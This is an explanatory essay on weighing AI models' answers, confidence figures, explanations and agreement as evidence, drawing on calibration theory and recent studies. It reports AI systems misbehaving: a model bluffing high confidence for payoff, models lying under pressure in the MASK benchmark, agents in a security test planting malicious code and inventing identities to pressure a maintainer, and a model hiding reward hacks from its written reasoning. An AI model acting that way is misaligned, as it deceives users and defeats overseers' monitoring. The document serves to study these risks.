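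Strong trust has a similar effect. Suppose a user is 90% sure that the agent is honest, has no idea whether it can do the task, and assumes that a strategic agent would always report high confidence. If the agent reports high confidence and fails, the user's trust in its honesty falls to 57% under Bayes' rule, and he would still delegate after another high report. A strategic agent with this much trust loses nothing by bluffing, so it does best to bluff every time. Arghal and colleagues call such a reputation "robust".

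If the user had started out 70% sure, the same failure would have lowered his confidence to 26%, and he would have stopped delegating. When one failure can end the delegation, a bluff on a hard task earns the agent one fee but loses it the next one 85% of the time. An agent that gives little weight to the next fee still bluffs on every hard task, while one that gives it enough weight bluffs on only some of them, and more often the more the user trusts it.

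A strategic agent may also understate its confidence, but only if the user thinks it is more likely to be strategic than honest.

### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, play the agent in the first round. They told the model its true chance of success in each trial, so it could not mislead out of ignorance. In 4,000 trials covering 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the present fee, it claimed high confidence on 98.3% of easy tasks and 56.0% of hard ones. The truth therefore affected its reports, but they also served its payoff. It bluffed less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

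The likelihood ratio of a high report is 0.983/0.560, or about 1.8. If half the tasks are easy, a high report raises the chance of success from 50% to 59.6%, just short of the 60% that makes delegation worthwhile. A user who knew he had such an agent should therefore do every task himself. A low report is far more informative, because it is about 26 times as probable for a hard task as for an easy one. The agent also loses a fee by giving a low report, and a source's reports against its own interest are often its most believable.

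Arghal and colleagues used these rates to calculate how much a user would lose by taking the reports at face value. On average across his possible beliefs, he would lose 68% of what he could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. About 71% of that loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so even a user who knew exactly how the agent misreported could avoid only the rest.

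They also tried real mathematics questions, asking the model to judge its own chance of being right. Outside the game, it reported an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 to 19 percentage points. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% of the time in it.

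These figures are poor estimates of how often an ordinary assistant bluffs. The experiment used one model, and its instructions called it strategic, pointed out that a strategic agent's signal need not be true, and told it to maximise its payoff. The rates also depended on the wording of the prompt, and with other prompts the loss for a trusting user reached 85%. The user was a set of equations that updated perfectly by Bayes' rule, whereas a real person might be more forgiving or stop using the model sooner. The experiment does show that a model can have an accurate estimate of its chance of success and still misreport it when its instructions reward doing so, so better self-assessment alone would not make its stated confidence trustworthy.

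### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

Users could protect themselves by comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. This test would have exposed the model in the mathematics test, because its stated confidence was too high on average. But passing this kind of test proves much less than failing it. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that forecasters who know nothing about the weather can make their stated probabilities match the frequency of rain as closely as they like, whatever the weather does.

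Foster and Vohra's later review, *Calibration* (2011), shows with a simple example why calibration is a weak standard. Suppose dry and rainy days alternate. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who correctly predicts each day with certainty. A forecaster who says 10% before dry days and 90% before rainy ones is not calibrated, but is far more useful than the one who always says 50%.

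The theorem also covers weather chosen to make the forecaster wrong. If he follows a fixed rule, it can rain whenever he gives a chance of rain below 50% and stay dry otherwise, which makes all his forecasts badly wrong. To avoid this, he has to choose his forecasts partly at random.

In the proof, Nature and the forecaster play a game in which Nature tries to make the calibration error large and the forecaster tries to make it small. If Nature had to reveal its plan first, including any probabilities in it, the forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain, round it slightly, and be almost perfectly calibrated. The minimax theorem implies that, in a finite game of this kind, a player who may randomise does no worse by having to choose first. The forecaster must therefore have a single randomised method that works against every plan.

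Stricter tests don't necessarily help. An ignorant forecaster can also pass a test that combines many separate checks, such as one that looks only at forecasts for days that follow rain. Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result in 2003. If a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts and nearly always passes someone who knows the true probabilities, then someone who knows nothing about them can nearly always pass it too.

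The randomised method requires feedback on past outcomes, which a language model that answers unrelated questions for different users may never receive. An easier method for a strategic source is to hide its bad answers among good ones. Suppose it gives 80% confidence to 100 hearing-aid recommendations, of which only 20 are right, and to 300 answers on other subjects, all of which are right. Of these 400 answers, 320 are correct, so the source is perfectly calibrated overall. Checking calibration within groups would expose it, but only if someone made hearing aids one of the groups.

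Foster and Vohra describe some ways around the impossibility results. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart designed a test that compares several forecasters and an ignorant one cannot reliably pass. Lance Fortnow and Vohra found a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which probably takes far more computing than the test. Scoring rules that reward confident, correct forecasts would rank the person who predicts every rainy day above the one who always says 50%, though they don't show that anyone knows the true probabilities.

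### Honesty measured apart from accuracy

Accuracy tests also don't distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that knows it and says something else. Laplace gave his witness separate probabilities of not being mistaken and of not deceiving. MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tries to measure both in language models. It puts each model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement, and separately asks it about the same fact several times in neutral terms. Another language model works out what each reply claims. MASK counts the statement made in that situation as a lie if it contradicts a consistent neutral answer, and measures accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the truth.

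Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Ten well-known models from 2024 and early 2025 lied on between 26.6% of examples (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2). Evasive replies did not count as lies. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A user who switched to a larger model at the time could reasonably trust its knowledge more but had no reason to think it more honest, though newer models may differ.

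Some of these lies matter more to a user than others. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK. In one, a person asks the model for disinformation, and in another, a person asks it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A model that complies is helping someone deceive others, but it may be honest with the person who asked. The examples closest to the self-serving assistant are those in which the developer's instructions privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. The lie rates are approximate, because the automatic verdicts agreed with human labels on only 86.4% of a sample of 150.

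In both MASK and the Confidence Game, researchers wrote the incentive to mislead into the prompt, but nobody asked for the deception in a July 2026 incident. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test of their hacking ability. The agents had internet access, and the testers had turned off some safety filters. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models and flagged 19 of those runs.

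When the agents invented a supporter, they were falsely reporting that other people wanted the code, and they did it because of what the report would achieve. The report is therefore strategic in the sense used here, although it was aimed at an outsider rather than the person instructing the agent.

The model that tried to plant the code was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and on 23 October AISI published an investigation into why it did so. Asking a model beforehand how it would behave may not reveal this kind of conduct. If a customer asks a shop's assistant whether it would ever put the shop's profits ahead of his hearing, an honest assistant and a strategic one would both say no.

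## Using a model's confidence and explanations as evidence

A language model often accompanies its answer with a percentage for how likely the answer is to be right, an explanation of why it is right, or some of the reasoning it wrote before answering. A user can treat each of these as evidence, but it helps only if it tends to differ between right and wrong answers. The likelihood ratio measures that difference, as it does for the answer itself.

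### Measuring stated confidence

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 68 right, and attaches one of three percentages to each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.26 |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.28 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.18 |

A calibration curve plots the share of right answers against the stated confidence. For a perfectly calibrated source, every point lies on the diagonal. This model's points all lie below it, so the model is overconfident. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each row, is 15.5 percentage points.

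The Brier score is the squared penalty used earlier to compare the four assistants, applied here to the model's own percentages. The model in the table scores 0.227, and lower is better. A source minimises its expected Brier score by reporting the probability it actually assigns rather than exaggerating.

A user mainly wants to know whether the model is more confident when it is right, and calibration does not guarantee that. A model that gave 68% every time would be perfectly calibrated, like the forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain. Its Brier score would even be slightly better, at 0.218, but its stated confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore also reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The model in the table scores 65%,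 and the one that always gives 68% scores 50%.

Poor calibration is also much easier to repair. Someone who has the table can read "95%" as 80%, "80%" as 60% and "60%" as 50%, which improves the Brier score to 0.202. Relabelling cannot help with a model that always gives the same figure.

The likelihood ratio of a confidence figure is the share of the model's right answers that carry it divided by the share of its wrong answers that do. The model in the table gives 95% for 40 of its 68 right answers and 10 of its 32 wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.9. For 80% the ratio is only 0.7. A user who knows the model's record should therefore become less confident on seeing "80%", because the model is right 68% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when it gives that figure.

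### What measurements have found

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put six sets of questions to 11 models from 2025 and earlier. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for the models, all but the smallest were underconfident.

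Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the subject by asking the models to guess the age at which someone of a given sex and minimum age would die. The models also estimated how likely each guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The real probabilities came from American life tables. On the hardest version, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of falling within the required range.

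People show the same pattern, and noise alone may explain it. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it falls too little when questions get harder and rises too little when they get easier. Users should trust a high stated confidence less on questions that are hard for the model, though they will often misjudge which questions those are.

Five of the models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Across all the life-expectancy questions, their average confidence was 53.5% and their guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right. The other six models averaged 66.5% confidence, and their guesses had a 52.8% chance of being right.

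ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four options each. A model that guessed at random and always gave 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, but five models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, came last with 0.367, and nearly all its percentages were either close to 25% or above 80%.

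Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so its actual score shows that it was more confident when it was right. But for a quarter of the questions, the wording alone was reason to be unsure. They asked about things like the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On an ordinary question, a model has to detect a gap in its knowledge without that help.

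Small models may hardly ever report low confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on maths problems. The models gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers, and even their wrong answers mostly came with one of a few high figures.

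*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a stated confidence is just more generated text, and that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. This can't be the whole explanation, since the reasoning models matched the life tables so closely on average. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that a model's internal activity contained a usable signal of uncertainty before any training in calibration. After such training, most of the model's remaining errors came with low confidence.

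### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers have had little incentive to make models admit ignorance, because most tests reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten influential tests of language models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

OpenAI measured the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions. These were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for outputs that score well. Human ratings may also worsen calibration, because raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

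Kalai and colleagues propose that existing tests state a confidence threshold *t* in their instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, a right one earns 1, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9,

which is positive only if *p* is above 90%.

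If models in ordinary use answered only when their confidence was above a set threshold, a user could learn something from the fact that a model had answered. When a model answers everything, that fact has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that the answer is right. But the rule works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. And a model that scores well on a test where the threshold is given may not hold back when no threshold is given.

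Rewarding calibration directly can also leave a model's confidence no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found this when they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based on the Brier score, even though its calibration error fell. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that the model has tried and been rewarded for, so a model that almost never states 30% confidence will almost never be rewarded for stating it when 30% is the right figure.

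Their remedy is to train the model on a wide range of confidence percentages before reinforcement learning. They had the model answer each question 50 times and calculated the share of answers that were right. They then set the target confidence halfway between that share and 100% for a right answer, or between that share and 0% for a wrong one. If 30 of the 50 were right, for example, the targets were 80% and 30%. The model trained on equal numbers of answers at each target. Across five training methods, this improved both calibration and how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, while accuracy stayed about the same.

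### When a percentage is informative

Stated confidence is most useful when a model doesn't know something and has some internal sign that it doesn't. A user might think a model's mistakes about birthdays are random until he notices that the model gave those answers low confidence. The random assistant's stated confidence doesn't predict its errors.

A model's stated percentage of confidence helps less when the model has learned something false. An assistant that is unreliable only on drug interactions could state the same confidence in its wrong answers about them as in its right answers on other subjects. A user with a record of which of its drug-interaction answers were right could still correct for the error. This is the purpose of checking calibration within groups of questions.

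A user's opinion that changes the agreeing assistant's answer may also raise its stated confidence, so the user should leave that opinion out here too. The self-serving assistant may deliberately overstate its confidence, as the model in the Confidence Game did. Low stated confidence from such an assistant is still good evidence, because the assistant gains by seeming sure.

### Explanations that persuade

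A model can write an explanation for almost any answer, so the fact that it gave one is almost no evidence that the answer is right (the likelihood ratio is about 1). An explanation is evidence only if right answers come with convincing explanations more often than wrong answers do.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people who can't solve a problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed each one eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment on top of their basic pay.

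There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw one additional text, which was either DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an explanation that argued for the answer, or an explanation that argued both for and against it. A different model wrote the last two kinds of explanation afterwards. The final column of the table gives the likelihood ratio for a participant's judgment that an answer is correct, which is the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones.

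| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 |
| Written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, one-sided explanations raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 4. Written reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The researchers conclude that both make people accept answers whether or not the answers are right, but their figures support this only for one-sided explanations. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47.3%) among people who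 saw no explanation.

The arguments for and against reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most while raising acceptance of right ones, but this is weak evidence that they are the best kind of explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Even if every judgment were independent, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between 54.2% and 46.9% about 30% of the time.

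Another question in the study provides stronger evidence that explanations mislead people. It asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Those who found the written reasoning helpful accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% for those who did not. The published figures imply that about 55% of the answers were right in the first group and about 44% in the second. Finding the reasoning helpful was therefore weak evidence that the answer was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, but people treated it as strong evidence.

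For the one-sided explanations, the corresponding shares of right answers were about 51% and 47%, so finding one helpful was almost no evidence that the answer was right. Yet people rated these explanations as helpful most often (83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the written reasoning).

Half of the answers in this experiment were wrong by design, far more than most users would encounter, so the rate of false trust would be lower in ordinary use. The study also prevented people from checking any part of an explanation, which is what makes explanations most valuable. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, observed that evaluators often don't check explanations even when checking is their job. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and let wrong but well-written answers pass.

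If the random assistant makes a calculation error, its explanation may show the faulty step. The drug-blind assistant will probably defend its wrong answer with equally wrong pharmacology, but it may name a mechanism that the user can look up. The agreeing assistant can find arguments for whatever view the user has stated, so it is safer to ask for the arguments on each side without stating a view. The self-serving assistant's explanation is the least useful because the assistant can select true facts that favour its brand, so its recommendation might be bad even if every sentence is accurate.

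### Whether the written reasoning is faithful

Reasoning that a model writes before it answers seems to be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, since it may have helped produce the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness is different from correctness. The drug-blind assistant could faithfully write out the false belief that led to its error. Another model might reach a right answer by copying a hint, then write a derivation that played no part in reaching it.

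One way to test faithfulness is to add a hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which models' reasoning was not always faithful, and others that found only a loose link between correct reasoning and correct answers.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalized reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of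 reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of solutions that indicate it became 26% more frequent.

Suppose the model took shortcuts in 100 of 1,000 solutions at the start, the number rose by 26% to 126, and its reasoning never mentioned a shortcut the model had not taken. The table shows what someone reading the reasoning would have found.

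| In 1,000 solutions | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Solutions with no mention of a shortcut | 911 | 920 |
| Share of those that took one anyway | 1.2% | 5.0% |

The model took more shortcuts, and when its reasoning showed no sign of a shortcut, it was about four times as likely to have taken one. A reader who counted only the mentions would wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

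On these assumptions, a model mentions a shortcut only if it used one, so a mention is conclusive evidence. If the model doesn't mention a shortcut, the odds that it used one are multiplied by the share of shortcuts that go unmentioned. The absence of a mention divided those odds by about nine at the start of training, but by less than three at the end.

The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the percentages may not apply to its products. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was not graded, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa cite this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

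Written reasoning can expose causes of error that a confidence percentage or a later explanation would leave out. The agreeing assistant might write that the user seems to prefer one answer, and the self-serving assistant might mention the brand it is supposed to promote. When DeepSeek-R1 planned a whole program for the Falun Gong in its reasoning and then refused to write it, the plan showed that it had not refused for lack of ability. Reasoning can also show where a random slip occurred, but it is not much help in finding a systematic error that the model has learned as fact.

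A strategic source is the hardest case because it benefits from leaving its aim out of its reasoning. Some models have considerable control over what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is exceptionally good at this, but nobody knew when Google released it because the test for this ability did not exist yet. Reasoning that shows no sign of deception is therefore weaker evidence of honesty when the model scores highly on such a test.

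Users also see less of the reasoning than testers do. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead of the full text, and a summary can omit the one line that mentions a hint or a shortcut. Some reasoning may not be in text at all. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report from before the release of OpenAI's Astra that the model would do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. Where that happens, even a complete and accurate transcript would leave out part of what produced the answer.

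## Combining reports from several models

If people can't tell from a model's confidence or explanation whether its answer is right, they can ask another model. Most will feel surer if the second model agrees, but how much surer they should be depends on how accurate the two models are and how often they make the same mistake.

### The rule for agreeing witnesses

Suppose two sources each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the listener has no idea of the answer beforehand. If the sources err independently, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They disagree on the other 18%. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. Multiplying the two reports' likelihood ratios, which are 9 each, gives the same odds.

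When independent reports are equally accurate, two that disagree cancel out, so only the margin between the two sides matters. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the example of 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, who split eight to six. The majority is right with a probability of 84.5%, the same as if only two advisers had answered and agreed. Some disagreement is also normal. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will be on each side in about 61% of votes, even though the majority is almost always right.

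Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. Laplace imagined two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, who both say that number 2 was drawn from an urn. If the urn holds only the numbers 1 and 2, the probability that they are right is 21/22. If it holds 100 numbers, the probability is 2,079/2,080, because two liars who choose separately will rarely choose the same number.

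He added the condition that the witnesses have no "secret agreement". If the two always name the same wrong number when they both lie, the probability falls back to 21/22 even with 100 numbers in the urn. If they have agreed to make that number 2 whenever possible, the probability falls to 17.5%.

### When the sources share errors

Suppose the two 90% sources are both wrong on 8% of yes-or-no questions instead of 1%. Each is then wrong alone on 2%, so they disagree on 4% and are both right on 88%. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 88 to 8, or 11 to 1. The second source's agreement therefore raises the listener's confidence only from 90% to 91.7%.

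In general, if each source is right with probability *p* and they disagree on a share *d* of questions, the odds on an answer they agree about are

(p − d/2) / (1 − p − d/2).

| How often two 90% sources disagree | How often both are wrong | Probability that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (independent errors) | 1% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 5% | 94.4% |
| 4% | 8% | 91.7% |
| Never | 10% | 90% |

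The less often two sources of a given accuracy disagree, the weaker their agreement is as evidence. So a user who knows roughly how accurate two models are on some kind of question can estimate how strong that evidence is by counting how often the models disagree, without checking any more answers.

An independent source that is right only 55% of the time would also raise the listener's confidence from 90% to 91.7% by agreeing. The second 90% source is still more useful when it disagrees, because the listener's confidence then drops to 50%, but this happens on only 4% of questions.

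When a question has more than two possible answers, two sources can both be wrong and disagree. If two sources were each right on 90% of four-option questions, and their errors were independent and spread evenly across the wrong options, they would choose the same wrong option only once in 300 questions. The odds that an answer they agreed on was correct would then be 243 to 1. If sources with the same accuracy were both wrong on 8% of questions and chose the same wrong option in 87% of those cases, the odds would be less than 13 to 1.

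### How often models make the same mistake

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. One Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different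 companies.

Newer models also tend to make errors together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two replies was better. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs are both wrong on about 4.9%. When the second agrees with the first, a user's confidence in the answer should therefore rise from 92% to about 95%. If their errors were independent, it should rise to more than 99%.

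Choosing models from different companies made little difference in that test. The correlation between two models' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. The correlation averaged 0.42 for pairs of leading models from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used these correlations to work out how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

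n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

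Some of these shared errors may come from the reference answers rather than the models. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and some of the sentences were ambiguous. But even on sentences where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 judges. Mistakes in an answer key can also make accurate models appear to share errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and traced some of this agreement to mistakes in the test. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the correlation between models from six developers was positive either way, but it depended heavily on how their answers were graded.

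### Why different models err alike

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a mistake that many websites repeat can end up in all the models. Developers also use similar training methods. Some train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and this can pass on the existing model's mistakes along with its knowledge.

Nobody has yet worked out how much each of these causes contributes. Kim and colleagues found that models shared more wrong answers if they had the same developer, the same underlying architecture or a similar size. When Hossain and colleagues applied one training method to three small models, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so that method alone probably doesn't explain why the leading models err together so often.

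In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models to estimate quantities ranging from very small to enormous. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the change typically coming at about two million. A user who asked several of them about a very large quantity would probably get several answers that were too low.

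### Asking one model again

Fortuna and Bertalanič also had each model answer every question about 350 times. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Combining 30 answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been independent and had no consistent direction, the reduction would have been at least 74%. The models were fairly small and had extended reasoning turned off.

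Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer can make the result worse. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, the majority of 11 answers is right only about 25% of the time. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), majority voting hurt one small model on 57% of a set of hard science questions and another on 66%. The problem can't be detected from the votes, because a model that is right 60% of the time produces the same splits.

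Written reasoning makes combining reports less useful in one respect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with and without written reasoning. They made fewer errors when they reasoned, but those errors were more often the same wrong answer repeated.

Solving a problem by a different method can help more than reasoning about it for longer. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took the most common of 16 answers to each of 150 competition maths questions and tested ways to correct it. When the most common answer was wrong, the right one was often not among the 16. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result, but writing and running a program corrected more errors than it introduced. Adding a second model improved on some of the weaker models' results but showed no clear advantage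 over using the more accurate model alone.

### Letting the models confer

Some systems let models read one another's answers and revise their own, which brings the answers closer together but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the models' consistent error on each question almost unchanged. *SLMJury* (2026) found that debating models never judged answers better than the best of them did alone. A model that was right could adopt another model's confident but wrong verdict.

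Models are too ready to accept answers from others. When Ravikiran and Vohra attributed a wrong option to an expert, models that had been right switched to it 41% of the time overall. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that human experts influence models more than other models do. Suppose a user pastes one model's answer into another and calls it an expert's. Each model alone is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the second model switches to the supposed expert's answer in 41% of disagreements, the odds that an agreed answer is right fall from 81 to 1 to about 18 to 1.

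Models can follow a source even when the prompt says it is worthless. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the two small models that followed hints from useless sources also moved slightly towards an answer suggested by someone the prompt described as malicious. Warning the models not to trust a quoted passage weakened its influence but did not remove it. Telling them directly that the answer was *not* a certain option, however, made them less likely to choose it.

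Guo and colleagues also trained a very small model to show how this could happen. They rewarded it equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one, and it learned to follow both. Ratings from people who like agreement could plausibly teach commercial models to do the same.

### Chains of report

A model that repeats what it has read is one link in a chain of reports. Laplace considered a fact that passes through 20 witnesses, each of whom reports it correctly nine times in ten. The probability that all 20 report it correctly is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. He compared this drop in probability to the way an object becomes harder to see through more panes of glass, and thought historians paid too little attention to the problem.

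A report passed through a long chain of witnesses becomes uninformative rather than probably false. On a yes-or-no question, a second error reverses the first, so the twentieth witness is still right 50.6% of the time. Hearing the report should barely change the listener's confidence.

Suppose a newspaper reports a study, a model summarises the newspaper's report on a website, and an assistant summarises the website for a user. If each of the three is accurate 95% of the time, the user gets an accurate account about 86% of the time. If ten websites copy the model's summary and the assistant cites them all, the user sees ten sources that all depend on that one summary.

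When AI models report in sequence, a later model can correct earlier errors by going back to the original material. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) recommends that doctors count a later AI agent's agreement as a second opinion only if it has re-examined the source material and contributed something, such as new evidence or a challenge to an unsupported claim. An agent labelled a radiologist that only restates the first agent's reading of a scan adds very little.

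### How people treat repeated reports

People often don't notice, or don't act on, the difference between several sources agreeing and one source being repeated. In *Any consensus will do*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2018) gave 240 people invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group read one article that said it would and one that said it wouldn't. The other two groups read four positive articles and one negative one. The four positive articles cited four different experts in one group and the same expert in the other.

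In *The Illusion of Consensus*, people who read four experts were 15 points more confident on a 100-point scale than a comparison group, and people who read one expert cited four times were 13 points more confident. The difference between these increases could easily have been due to chance. Participants could identify the experts they had read about better than chance, so poor memory doesn't seem to explain the result. A second experiment with student essays about a Swedish tax produced increases of about 8 points in both cases. The effect persisted even after people had said that independent sources were more believable.

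This is not always a mistake, because four journalists might each have checked the expert's claim, or chosen that expert because the argument was the best available. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes research by Saoirse Connor Desai's team in which the effect was smaller when people learned how the original sources had used evidence.

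People also trust sources less when told that the sources share a background. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, told 100 people that three economists were each certain the stock market would soon crash. Participants trusted the first economist more as the others agreed, but trusted the economists less after learning that all three had studied at the same school and used the same economic models. Chatbot users are seldom reminded that different AI models may share a background.

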